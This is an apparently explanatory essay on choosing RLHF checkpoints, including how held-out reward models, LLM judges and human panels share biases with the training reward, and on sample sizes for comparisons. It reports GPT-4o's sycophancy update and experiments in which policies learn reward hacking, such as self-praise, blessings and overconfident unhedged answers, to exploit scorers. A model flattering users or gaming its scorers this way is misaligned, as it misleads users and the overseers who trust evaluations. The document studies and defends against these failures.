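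The A/B test probably shared an error with the training reward. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this signal weakened the main one that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it wasn't a fully held-out scorer, and adding more users would only have made its misleading result more certain.

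*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's initial explanation from April 29, also said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer today may think differently after a month of them, and a thumbs-up or a single comparison can't capture that change. OpenAI also promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

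The system prompt may also have been part of the original problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If so, testers who tried the same checkpoint with a different system message could have judged it differently.

OpenAI afterwards committed to treating issues with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

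The episode is only thin evidence that a few experts are better judges than thousands of users, because OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were uneasy or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they feel that something is off about every new model, their warning is not very informative. The testers also didn't identify the fault. The episode does support following up such a remark before the decision. Comparing the old and new versions on a few dozen prompts in which a user proposes something unwise would have taken little effort.

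### Faults that a small panel catches and misses

Whether a panel notices a fault seems to depend mainly on whether it is visible in the answer itself and whether raters dislike it.

| Fault | What a small panel is likely to do | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or repetitive language | Reject it after a few comparisons | Nothing |
| An unwelcome change in tone or style | Notice it, perhaps without being able to name it | Space for written comments |
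| A convincing wrong answer | Accept it, more often as training continues | Questions with known answers, and more time |
| Flattery and agreement with the user | Often prefer it | Tests written for that fault |
| Harm that builds up over weeks of use | Miss it | A gradual release with monitoring |
| A rare but serious failure | Probably never see it | Prompts designed to provoke it |

The last row follows from arithmetic. If a checkpoint gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a panel that reads its answers to 300 prompts has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. Losing one comparison out of 300 would change the win rate by only a third of a percentage point, so the dangerous answer would probably not affect the choice unless raters could report it separately.

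Written comments are therefore worth collecting alongside the votes. The team should read them before looking at the win rates, because it's easy to dismiss a complaint about a checkpoint after seeing it win, as OpenAI did. If several raters independently make the same complaint about a checkpoint, the team can write prompts to test for that fault and run them on all the shortlisted checkpoints.

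## Biases that the scorer shares with the training reward

A held-out reward model, an LLM judge and a group of raters can all overrate the same answers that the training reward overrates. In the eight-checkpoint example, this error is harmless if it stays constant, but it can lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint if it grows over the run.

### How a growing error moves the peak

Gold quality in the example follows d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL distance, α = 1 and β = 0.4. Suppose a scorer adds an error of b·d. Its scores then follow d(α + b − β log d), which is the same kind of curve with a larger α, so its peak lies at

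exp((α + b)/β − 1) = d*·exp(b/β).

| Error per unit of d (b) | Peak of the scorer's curve | Checkpoint selected | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 8 | 0.44 |

With b = 0.3, the curve would peak after the end of the run, so the scorer selects the last checkpoint, as the training reward does.

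If the checkpoints are close together, the regret is about d*·b²/(2β) for small b. Halving a small bias therefore cuts the regret to about a quarter, so even a partial correction is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues found that β shrinks as the reward model grows, so the same bias causes more regret when the training reward model is larger. A scorer that is too harsh on late checkpoints causes less regret than one that is too generous by the same amount, as the rows for −0.2 and 0.2 show.

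Scoring more prompts does not correct the bias. If b = 0.2 and the difference between the scores of checkpoint 7's and checkpoint 4's answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 2, the scorer ranks checkpoint 7 higher about 80% of the time with 20 prompts, even though it is the worse checkpoint. With 200 prompts, the scorer makes this mistake more than 99% of the time.

A fixed scorer's error can grow during a run if the scorer shares a bias with the training reward. Suppose the scorer always gives 0.1 too much for every 100 extra tokens, and the training reward also overvalues length. If training makes answers 200 tokens longer from each checkpoint to the next, the scorer's error grows by 0.2 per checkpoint, so b is 0.2. If the scorer overvalued rhymes instead, its error would stay about constant, because nothing in training pushes the policy to rhyme.

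### Where shared errors come from

The most direct source of these biases is shared preference data, as in *AlpacaFarm*, where the same GPT-4 prompt both labelled the training pairs and judged the policies.

An experiment in *PoEM* (2026) gives an idea of how much the data matter compared with the base model. The experiment tested how well combinations of other reward models could reproduce the scores of an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. Five smaller models from the same family, trained on the same preference data but from different pretrained models, together explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores among answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. The best single model explained 84% in the first set and 43% in the second.

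A held-out reward model that learned from the same comparisons as the training reward can therefore be close to a copy of it, even if its size and base model are different. Changing the base model may help less than the earlier table of options for held-out reward models suggests. Some of the difference may come from model quality, because the Skywork models scored 61 to 76 on a standard benchmark, while the four of the other nine models that are listed on that benchmark scored 26 to 58.

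Reward models with different names can share training data. INF-ORM-70B comes from a different developer than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and has nearly nine times as many parameters, but its training data derive from Skywork's (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*). Both models also build on Llama 3.1. If a team trained against the Skywork model and used INF-ORM-70B as an independent check, INF-ORM-70B would probably make many of the same mistakes.

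*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that open reward models built on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families inherit value biases from their base models. Two reward models trained on separate preference data can therefore still share biases if they started from the same pretrained model.

Scorers that share no training data or base model may still favour the same features, such as length, tidy formatting, a confident tone, flattery or self-praise. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

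Length bias varied more across the five models. The oldest rewarded longer answers, while several newer ones penalized them so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Other comparisons also show that reward models can have opposite biases. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models, reports that a Skywork model penalized confidence and formatting while ArmoRM rewarded them. Both strongly penalized sycophancy. The confidence result seems to conflict with that of Fein and colleagues, who tested five models, including three from Skywork. The two studies may have used different versions or measured confidence differently, so it's safer to test the particular model than to rely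 on a published profile.

Scorers with opposite biases are useful as a pair. If one overrates late checkpoints by 0.1·d and the other underrates them by the same amount, their curves peak at d = 5.8 and d = 3.5, on either side of the true peak at d = 4.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had picked randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time on Helm and 13% on Hugging Face. Some of this agreement may not come from shared training, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

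Picking a judge from another developer helped less than one might expect. In a regression on the Helm data, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by only 2 points, while agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and higher accuracy about 5. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to share them with other strong models.

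Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because both often picked the same wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy, and found that judges favour models that resemble them and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

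This matters for choosing checkpoints because training can make a policy resemble a judge. If the training labels came from the judge's own model family, the policy learns slightly more of that family's mistakes by each checkpoint, and the judge overrates it more as d grows. Neither study followed a policy through training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges of a different design make different mistakes. A decision model returns probabilities over a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. They compared two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a rubric criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human labels.

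In each of the seven sets of answers that people had mostly graded on a scale, the researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident. The LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The pattern also held for more expensive LLM judges from the same three developers. A verdict that several judges give with high confidence can therefore be wrong.

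However, some of these errors may not be real mistakes. In the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges also saw rewritten criteria instead of the raters' original instructions, so they may have missed a grading convention that the raters knew. But disagreement among raters can't explain the repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

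The judges also had more in common than their designs suggest. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the Decider's released training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and that one of the three LLM judges was GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same model family. They don't know how many examples Sol labelled, and the developers of the other judges don't disclose their training data.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

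Length is the easiest bias to measure, so teams often correct for it by subtracting a penalty for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can go wrong. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, using the reward

reward model's score − λ·(number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value. At the strongest penalty, answers were shorter, as intended, but the policy had become more confident and less accurate.

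| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage. This is probably because hedging takes extra words and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so under the penalty, dropping a hedge raises the reward in two ways. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because optimization moves from the corrected feature to a related one.

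No score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the outcome also depends on the policy that training starts from. The proof constructs four starting policies for which the same reward model and the same correction give identical test scores but different outcomes. To tell the outcomes apart, a team has to optimize a policy against the corrected reward, then measure its true quality and the features the correction didn't target. Of 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning, none reported enough to do this.

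Correcting a scorer for length is safer when the scorer is used only for selection, because the policy never trains on its scores and so can't become overconfident as a result. Choosing the best of eight checkpoints still favours the one whose errors the scorer overrates most, but this effect is far weaker than that of training on the scores for hundreds of steps.

Correcting the scorer for length can still lead to the wrong choice if the scorer has other biases. Suppose that 0.2·d of its 0.3·d error comes from length and 0.1·d from confident wording. Removing the length part changes the selection from checkpoint 8 to checkpoint 6, which is better but still past the peak. If the policy was trained with a length penalty, the correction may barely help, because the answers have stopped getting longer and the remaining drift is toward confident wording.

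A length correction can also be too strong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a conflict online and whom other readers had judged at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A selection scorer that penalizes length too heavily could therefore favour a more flattering checkpoint.

The correction also needs to work among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on one benchmark. But among answers to the same prompt, the four best reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction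 that had taken. A team choosing a checkpoint compares answers to the same prompts, so it should estimate the correction by comparing the checkpoints' own answers to the same prompt.

### Tests for shared errors

Before testing the scorer, the team should measure how the policy has changed. For each checkpoint, it can plot average length, amount of formatting, share of hedged answers, and how often the policy drops a correct answer when the user objects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The team can ignore a feature that stays flat throughout the run, since a scorer's preference for it can't change which checkpoint scores highest.

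If answers get longer during training, the team can compare checkpoints within bands of equal length. Suppose a scorer gives an early checkpoint's short answers an average of 1.0 and its long ones 2.0, and gives a late checkpoint's short answers 0.8 and its long ones 1.8. The late checkpoint is worse in both bands. But if 20% of the early checkpoint's answers and 80% of the late one's are long, the overall averages are 1.2 and 1.6, and the late checkpoint appears better. Harder prompts also tend to get longer answers, so the comparison should use answers to the same prompt. Sampling several answers per prompt from each checkpoint makes it easier to find pairs of similar length. This comparison can't show whether the extra length was useful, so people have to judge that.

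A team can estimate a bias more directly by taking answers from its own checkpoints, adding only the suspected feature, and scoring both versions. Fein and colleagues tested length this way, using a language model to make correct answers to school maths problems more verbose, from about 171 words to 477. The same method works for hedges, headings, compliments to the user or a closing line praising the answer.

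The bias between two checkpoints is the change in score from adding a feature, multiplied by the increase in the share of answers that have it. If adding self-praise raises the score by 0.5, and the share of answers with self-praise rises from 5% at checkpoint 4 to 45% at checkpoint 8, the scorer overrates checkpoint 8 by 0.2 relative to checkpoint 4. A lead of 0.15 for checkpoint 8 would then not show that it is better. The estimate should cover one feature at a time, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and profession, so their overall bias scores were close to zero.

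A team with human comparisons can also count how often the held-out scorer agrees with the training reward on pairs where people disagree with the reward. This count is easy to misread because some of the human votes are wrong. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, a single rater picks it 75% of the time, and the training reward and the judge each pick it 80% of the time, with independent errors. The judge will still agree with the reward on 54% of the pairs where the rater and the reward disagree. If the team uses only pairs on which three raters agree, the figure drops to 28%. A judge that agrees with the reward much more often than expected from independent errors probably shares some of the reward's errors, although pairs that are hard for every scorer also raise the figure. Comparing several judges of similar accuracy on the same pairs would help distinguish these two explanations.

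These tests need a suspected feature or a set of human labels. A more expensive test is to train a policy against a judge with a bias that the team has put there on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for such experiments. One judge grades the answer against a rubric, and another checks only whether the answer contains a particular feature. The training reward is

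rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present.

Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts earning the bonus at the expense of the rubric score. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following data (VerInstruct) and medical data (HealthBench), giving the bonus for one of four features: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or explicit self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The table gives the step at which this became clear and compares each model with one trained on the same data without a bonus. Task scores come from an instruction-following benchmark in the first four rows and from HealthBench in the rest. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark on which an LLM judge compares answers in pairs.

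| Training data | Bonus for | Onset step | Score on the task | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Nothing | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | Nothing | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
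| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Every policy that exploited the bonus did worse on its own task, by 3 to 11 points. Arena-Hard scores often didn't reflect this drop. The self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct did worst of the four on instruction following and best on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the LLM judge may favour the patterns the policy had learned. The differences on Arena-Hard are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but a team selecting by that score would have had little warning of the drop.

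The policy found a bonus sooner when the feature that earned it already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and it took over 450 steps to spread. Particular words and blessings were about equally common in both and spread within about 120 steps. Common features of good answers, such as thoroughness and clear structure, may therefore be the first that a policy learns to exaggerate, and they are also the ones that a second scorer is most likely to reward.

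To test the scorer used to select checkpoints, a team can add a bonus to the training reward for a feature that the scorer might favour, train a small policy, and have the scorer rate its checkpoints. If the rubric score falls once the policy starts exploiting the bonus but the scorer's ratings keep rising, the scorer shares the bias. The run has to be long enough for slow features such as self-praise to appear. Passing the test is weak evidence about features that the team didn't think of, and the rubric judge in CHERRL has its own biases.

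Wang and colleagues also found that comparing early answers with late ones can reveal a shortcut without access to the bonus. An LLM agent given only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from the training logs placed the shortcut's onset within 16 steps of the reference in five of six runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the shortcut in three of the six.

### What a panel of judges can and can't remove

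A panel of judges from several developers reduces errors that only one of them makes, such as a preference for answers from its own model family. It also reduces random noise, but by less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the error variance by a third, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than half.

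Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. If three judges' errors grow as 0.2·d, 0.2·d and −0.1·d, their average error is 0.1·d, and the panel selects checkpoint 6 instead of checkpoint 7. If all three overrate late checkpoints by 0.2·d, the panel selects checkpoint 7, as each judge would alone.

Ensembles of reward models have the same limit. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But all the members still rewarded some of the same faults, and the policy exploited them. This is consistent with what Bai and colleagues warned, that their two sets of reward models might fail in correlated ways.

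Later results are similar. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from three developers, but all five penalized hedging, so an ensemble of them would have done so too. Rao and Callison-Burch combined their judges into juries that took the median verdict, but no jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Letting a decision model handle the easy cases and passing the others to an inexpensive LLM judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. These combinations often reduced the cost, however.

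A more ambitious approach is to estimate the shared error and remove it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and hidden factors, such as length, that affect several judges at once. It estimates both from the correlations among the judges, without human labels. With 11 to 20 small open models as judges, a majority vote matched human preferences on 51.7% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, barely better than guessing. A simple average reached 55.1%, and the better of the paper's two methods reached 58.0%. The gains varied across datasets, and on three others the same method did worse than a majority vote.

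By default, Zhao and colleagues' method treats the hidden factor that accounts for most of the variation the judges share as quality. This is reasonable for answers from many different models but risky for late checkpoints from one run, which may differ more in length or confidence than in quality. The method could then treat length as quality and remove the real quality as a bias. When the default is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor. They also correlate each factor with features of the answers. In a set of peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of about 0.49 with length.

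A shared prompt can also undo the benefit of having different judges. Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges from three developers, yet the panel reversed its verdict on the same checkpoint when the rubric was removed. A panel should vary the prompt as well as the model, and the team should plot each judge's scores across checkpoints separately. If the curves peak at different checkpoints, the spread shows how much the choice depends on the judge. If they all peak late while the answers grow longer and more confident, their agreement is weak evidence that the late checkpoints are better, and the team needs human comparisons on questions with known answers so that length and confidence don't mislead the raters too.

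## How many comparisons are needed, and what they cost

More comparisons make a scorer's average verdict more precise but can't remove a shared bias, so the sample sizes below assume the scorer's mistakes are random. Even under that assumption, the number of comparisons needed ranges from a few dozen to tens of millions, depending on which two checkpoints the team wants to tell apart.

### The sample size for two checkpoints

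Suppose raters compare n pairs of answers, one from each checkpoint, and let w be the true win rate of the better checkpoint. If the two were equally good, the observed win rate would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. The usual test, at the 5% significance level, declares a difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To pass this threshold 80% of the time (a statistical power of 80%), the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

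w − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n,

which gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/(w − 0.5)² = 1.96/(w − 0.5)².

(The 1.96 in the last expression is 2.8²/4 and matches the threshold only by coincidence.) *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with 90% power, which raises the constant to 2.63 and so requires about a third more pairs.

The table applies both versions to the example with eight checkpoints.

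| Checkpoint 4 against | Win rate of checkpoint 4 | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 57 | 76 |
| 2 | 58.3% | 280 | 380 |
| 3 | 52.5% | 3,100 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 50.02% | 48 million | 65 million |
| 6 | 52.1% | 4,700 | 6,200 |
| 7 | 55.7% | 600 | 800 |
| 8 | 60.7% | 170 | 230 |

With 300 pairs from a small panel, a team can detect a win rate of 58%. That is enough to reject checkpoints 1, 2 and 8, but not to rank checkpoints 3 to 6 or identify the best checkpoint.

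The actual numbers will be somewhat higher. If rewards within each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1, the win rate against checkpoint 8 falls to about 58%, and the number of pairs needed rises from 170 to 300. The formula also counts only comparisons with a winner. If a fifth of all comparisons end in a tie, getting 170 decisive ones takes about 210 pairs.

These sample sizes are needed to demonstrate a difference between two checkpoints. A team that just has to choose one can keep whichever wins more comparisons, which takes far fewer. With 50 pairs, checkpoint 4 would beat checkpoint 8 about 94% of the time and checkpoint 6 about 61% of the time. The team would wrongly choose checkpoint 6 more often, but its regret is small, so the average loss (the chance of a wrong choice times its regret) is about 0.03 in both cases.

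For a margin δ = w − 0.5, the regret of a wrong choice is about 4δ, and its probability after n comparisons is about Φ(−2δ√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average loss is the product of the two, which peaks at about 0.34/√n when 2δ√n is about 0.75. With 100 comparisons, the average loss is therefore at most about 0.03 in reward units, whatever the true gap between the two checkpoints. A team can therefore choose a checkpoint with far fewer than the 4,700 comparisons in the table, as long as it doesn't claim that its choice is the best one.

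Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons and putting the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, so the formula requires 731. But with only 50 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 63%, and the required number anything from about 160 upwards. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against calculating an experiment's power from its own result, and suggests computing it for a range of plausible differences. A team choosing a checkpoint can instead start from the smallest loss in reward it cares about. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of 55% and requires about 780 pairs.

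### How small most human evaluations are

Published human evaluations have often been too small by this standard. Card and colleagues surveyed 117 comparisons between a new model and its best baseline in 41 papers from a 2019 conference on language processing. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 rated items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. In simulations based on the variation in several large rating datasets, this design was underpowered unless the difference between the models was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

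The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that the median human evaluation used 100 texts. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that an evaluation with 100 summaries would detect a small difference between two systems about 20% of the time, and one with 500 summaries about half the time.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. Card and colleagues imagine a system that 65% of people prefer. A study of 100 people detects the preference over 80% of the time, but a study of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18 prefer the system, so any study of that size that detects the preference reports it as at least 72%.

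Larger evaluations haven't removed the problem, because the differences of interest have shrunk too. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, Lee found six with win rates within 10 points of 50%. These six would need a median of 506 votes for 90% power. In October 2026, the top model on the site's mathematics leaderboard could have had any rank from 1 to 29 given the votes so far (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

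Checkpoints from one run are usually harder to separate than models on a leaderboard. The median margin among Lee's 34 pairs was 32 points, which 26 votes are enough to detect. In the example, even checkpoint 1, the earliest, is only 19 points behind.

Lee argues that curated prompts, such as those in the benchmark MT-Bench, make differences easier to detect than the open-ended questions on Chatbot Arena. The evidence is mixed. For the same pairs of models, verdicts varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena. But in Lee's figures, the margins at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles are smaller on MT-Bench, though for a different and smaller set of pairs. If users will ask other kinds of questions, a comparison on curated prompts also doesn't directly measure performance on those.

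### What a noisy judge costs

If a judge disagrees with people at random, the margin shrinks by a factor of 2a − 1, where a is its agreement rate, and the comparison takes 1/(2a − 1)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at 90% agreement, 2.8 times at 80%, and 25 times at 60%. At 68%, the rate GPT-5.2 reached on Chatbot Arena votes, comparing checkpoints 4 and 8 takes about 1,300 pairs instead of 170, and comparing checkpoints 4 and 6 takes about 36,000 instead of 4,700.

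This calculation can greatly overstate the number of pairs needed, because it counts every disagreement as the judge's error, even those caused by noise in the human votes. Suppose again that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each checkpoint, and that a judge always picks the answer with the higher true reward. The judge would agree with single human votes only about 73% of the time, so the formula would predict that it needs about 1,400 pairs to separate checkpoints 4 and 8. It would actually prefer checkpoint 4 in 62% of pairs and need only about 130, fewer than the 300 that people would need, because its verdicts don't have the noise of individual votes.

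Real judges fall between a perfect judge and one that flips human labels at random, so it's better to measure the judge's margin directly, on the same human-judged early and late answers the team uses to test its prompt. It's also fairer to measure the judge's agreement with the majority of several raters than with one rater.

A reward model gives a number instead of a vote, and the size of the difference carries information. If Δ is the average difference between two checkpoints' scores and s is the standard deviation of the difference from prompt to prompt, the number of prompts is

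n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/Δ².

Only the ratio of s to Δ matters, so the scale of the scores makes no difference. In the same example, a reward model that scored every answer correctly would separate checkpoints 4 and 8 with about 80 prompts. A real reward model would need more, but it costs so little to run that the number of prompts is rarely the limiting factor.

### Using the same prompts for every checkpoint

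When a team scores each checkpoint separately, with a rubric or against a fixed baseline, it also needs fewer prompts if it gives every checkpoint the same ones and analyses the score differences prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for every checkpoint, and taking the difference cancels this shared variation. If two checkpoints' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r across prompts, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of prompts needed per checkpoint.

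Testing checkpoints on the same questions can determine whether a difference between them is distinguishable from chance. Suppose checkpoint A answers 70% of 500 factual questions correctly and checkpoint B 66%. If they had answered different questions, the 4-point difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose they answered the same questions and were both right or both wrong on 450 of them, while only A was right on 35 and only B on 15. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 50 questions on which they differed, and a split of 35 to 15 is 2.8 standard errors from an even one. In Card and colleagues' simulations, power also rises as the two models agree on more items. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to agree on most items, so pairing is especially useful for comparing them.

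Researchers often compare models on the same prompts without a paired analysis. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) compares models by their win rates against a fixed opponent on 805 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points. The paper treats the win rates as independent, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, and a gap of 5 points could fall short of significance. The paper acknowledges that shared prompts call for a paired analysis and describes gaps of a few points as only suggestive. A paired analysis of the same data might well have supported firmer conclusions.

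### Several comparisons from one prompt or one rater

Repeated comparisons on one prompt, or in one live conversation, are worth less than separate ones, and the loss is easy to calculate. With k comparisons per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

For example, 300 choices from 75 live conversations, with a within-conversation correlation of ρ = 0.3, are worth about 158 independent comparisons. Treating them as 300 would make the result look more certain than it is. An easy safeguard is to average the comparisons within each prompt and calculate the standard error from these averages. Another is the bootstrap, in which the team repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement and recalculates the difference each time. Each prompt's comparisons have to stay together in the draw.

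The same correlation makes it better to collect one rating per prompt, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did. With 300 ratings in total, one rater on each of 300 prompts can detect a win rate of 58% or higher, while three raters on each of 100 prompts can detect only about 60% or higher. Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their simulations compared three raters with ten on the same number of items, so the larger design also had over three times as many ratings. Extra raters make sense when suitable prompts are scarce or when reading the material takes most of the time.

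Ratings from the same person are correlated too, and this matters more for a small panel. Suppose raters' personal win rates for checkpoint 4 have a standard deviation of 7 points because their tastes differ, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.02. Five raters judging 60 pairs each would then provide the equivalent of about 140 independent comparisons, while thirty raters judging 10 each would provide about 250.

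Lee calculates the extreme case, in which all the judgments form one cluster. Even with ρ = 0.001, a comparison that should take 1,051 judgments can't reach 90% power at any sample size. This is far too pessimistic for ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, because visitors rarely enter the same prompt, and Lee found almost no effect of clustering by prompt there. But it describes a single rater or LLM judge quite well, because beyond some point more verdicts only measure that scorer's preferences more precisely.

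Concentrating the ratings on certain kinds of prompt usually doesn't help. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread over many kinds of prompt, no allocation does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. Concentrating helps when a few kinds account for most of the difference, which could happen if a policy has learned to answer every sensitive question in the same exaggerated way. But the team would first have to use some ratings to find those kinds.

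### Testing several checkpoints

At a 5% significance level, about one in twenty tests between equally good checkpoints will show a false difference. Someone who tests all 28 pairings of eight checkpoints is likely to find a difference even if there is none. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Comparing one favourite with the seven others then raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.69 standard errors. The number of pairs needed to compare checkpoints 4 and 8 rises from 170 to about 270, or to about 340 if all 28 pairings are tested. Holm's method tests the clearest difference at the strictest level and relaxes the level for each one after it. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real differences.

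Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score doesn't require this correction, but the winner's score will be too high. If eight equally good checkpoints each face a baseline on 300 prompts and their errors are independent, the best observed win rate will be about 4 points above the true win rate on average. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the final quality estimate has to come from fresh prompts.

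### Combining many judge verdicts with a few human ones

People are expensive and judges are biased, but a team can use a small number of human votes to correct a large number of judge verdicts. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). For two checkpoints, it has four steps:

1. The judge compares the two checkpoints on n prompts.
2. People compare them on m further prompts, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge compares those too.
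3. The team calculates the judge's average error on the m prompts, which is the judge's win rate minus the human win rate.
4. It subtracts this error from the judge's win rate on the n prompts.

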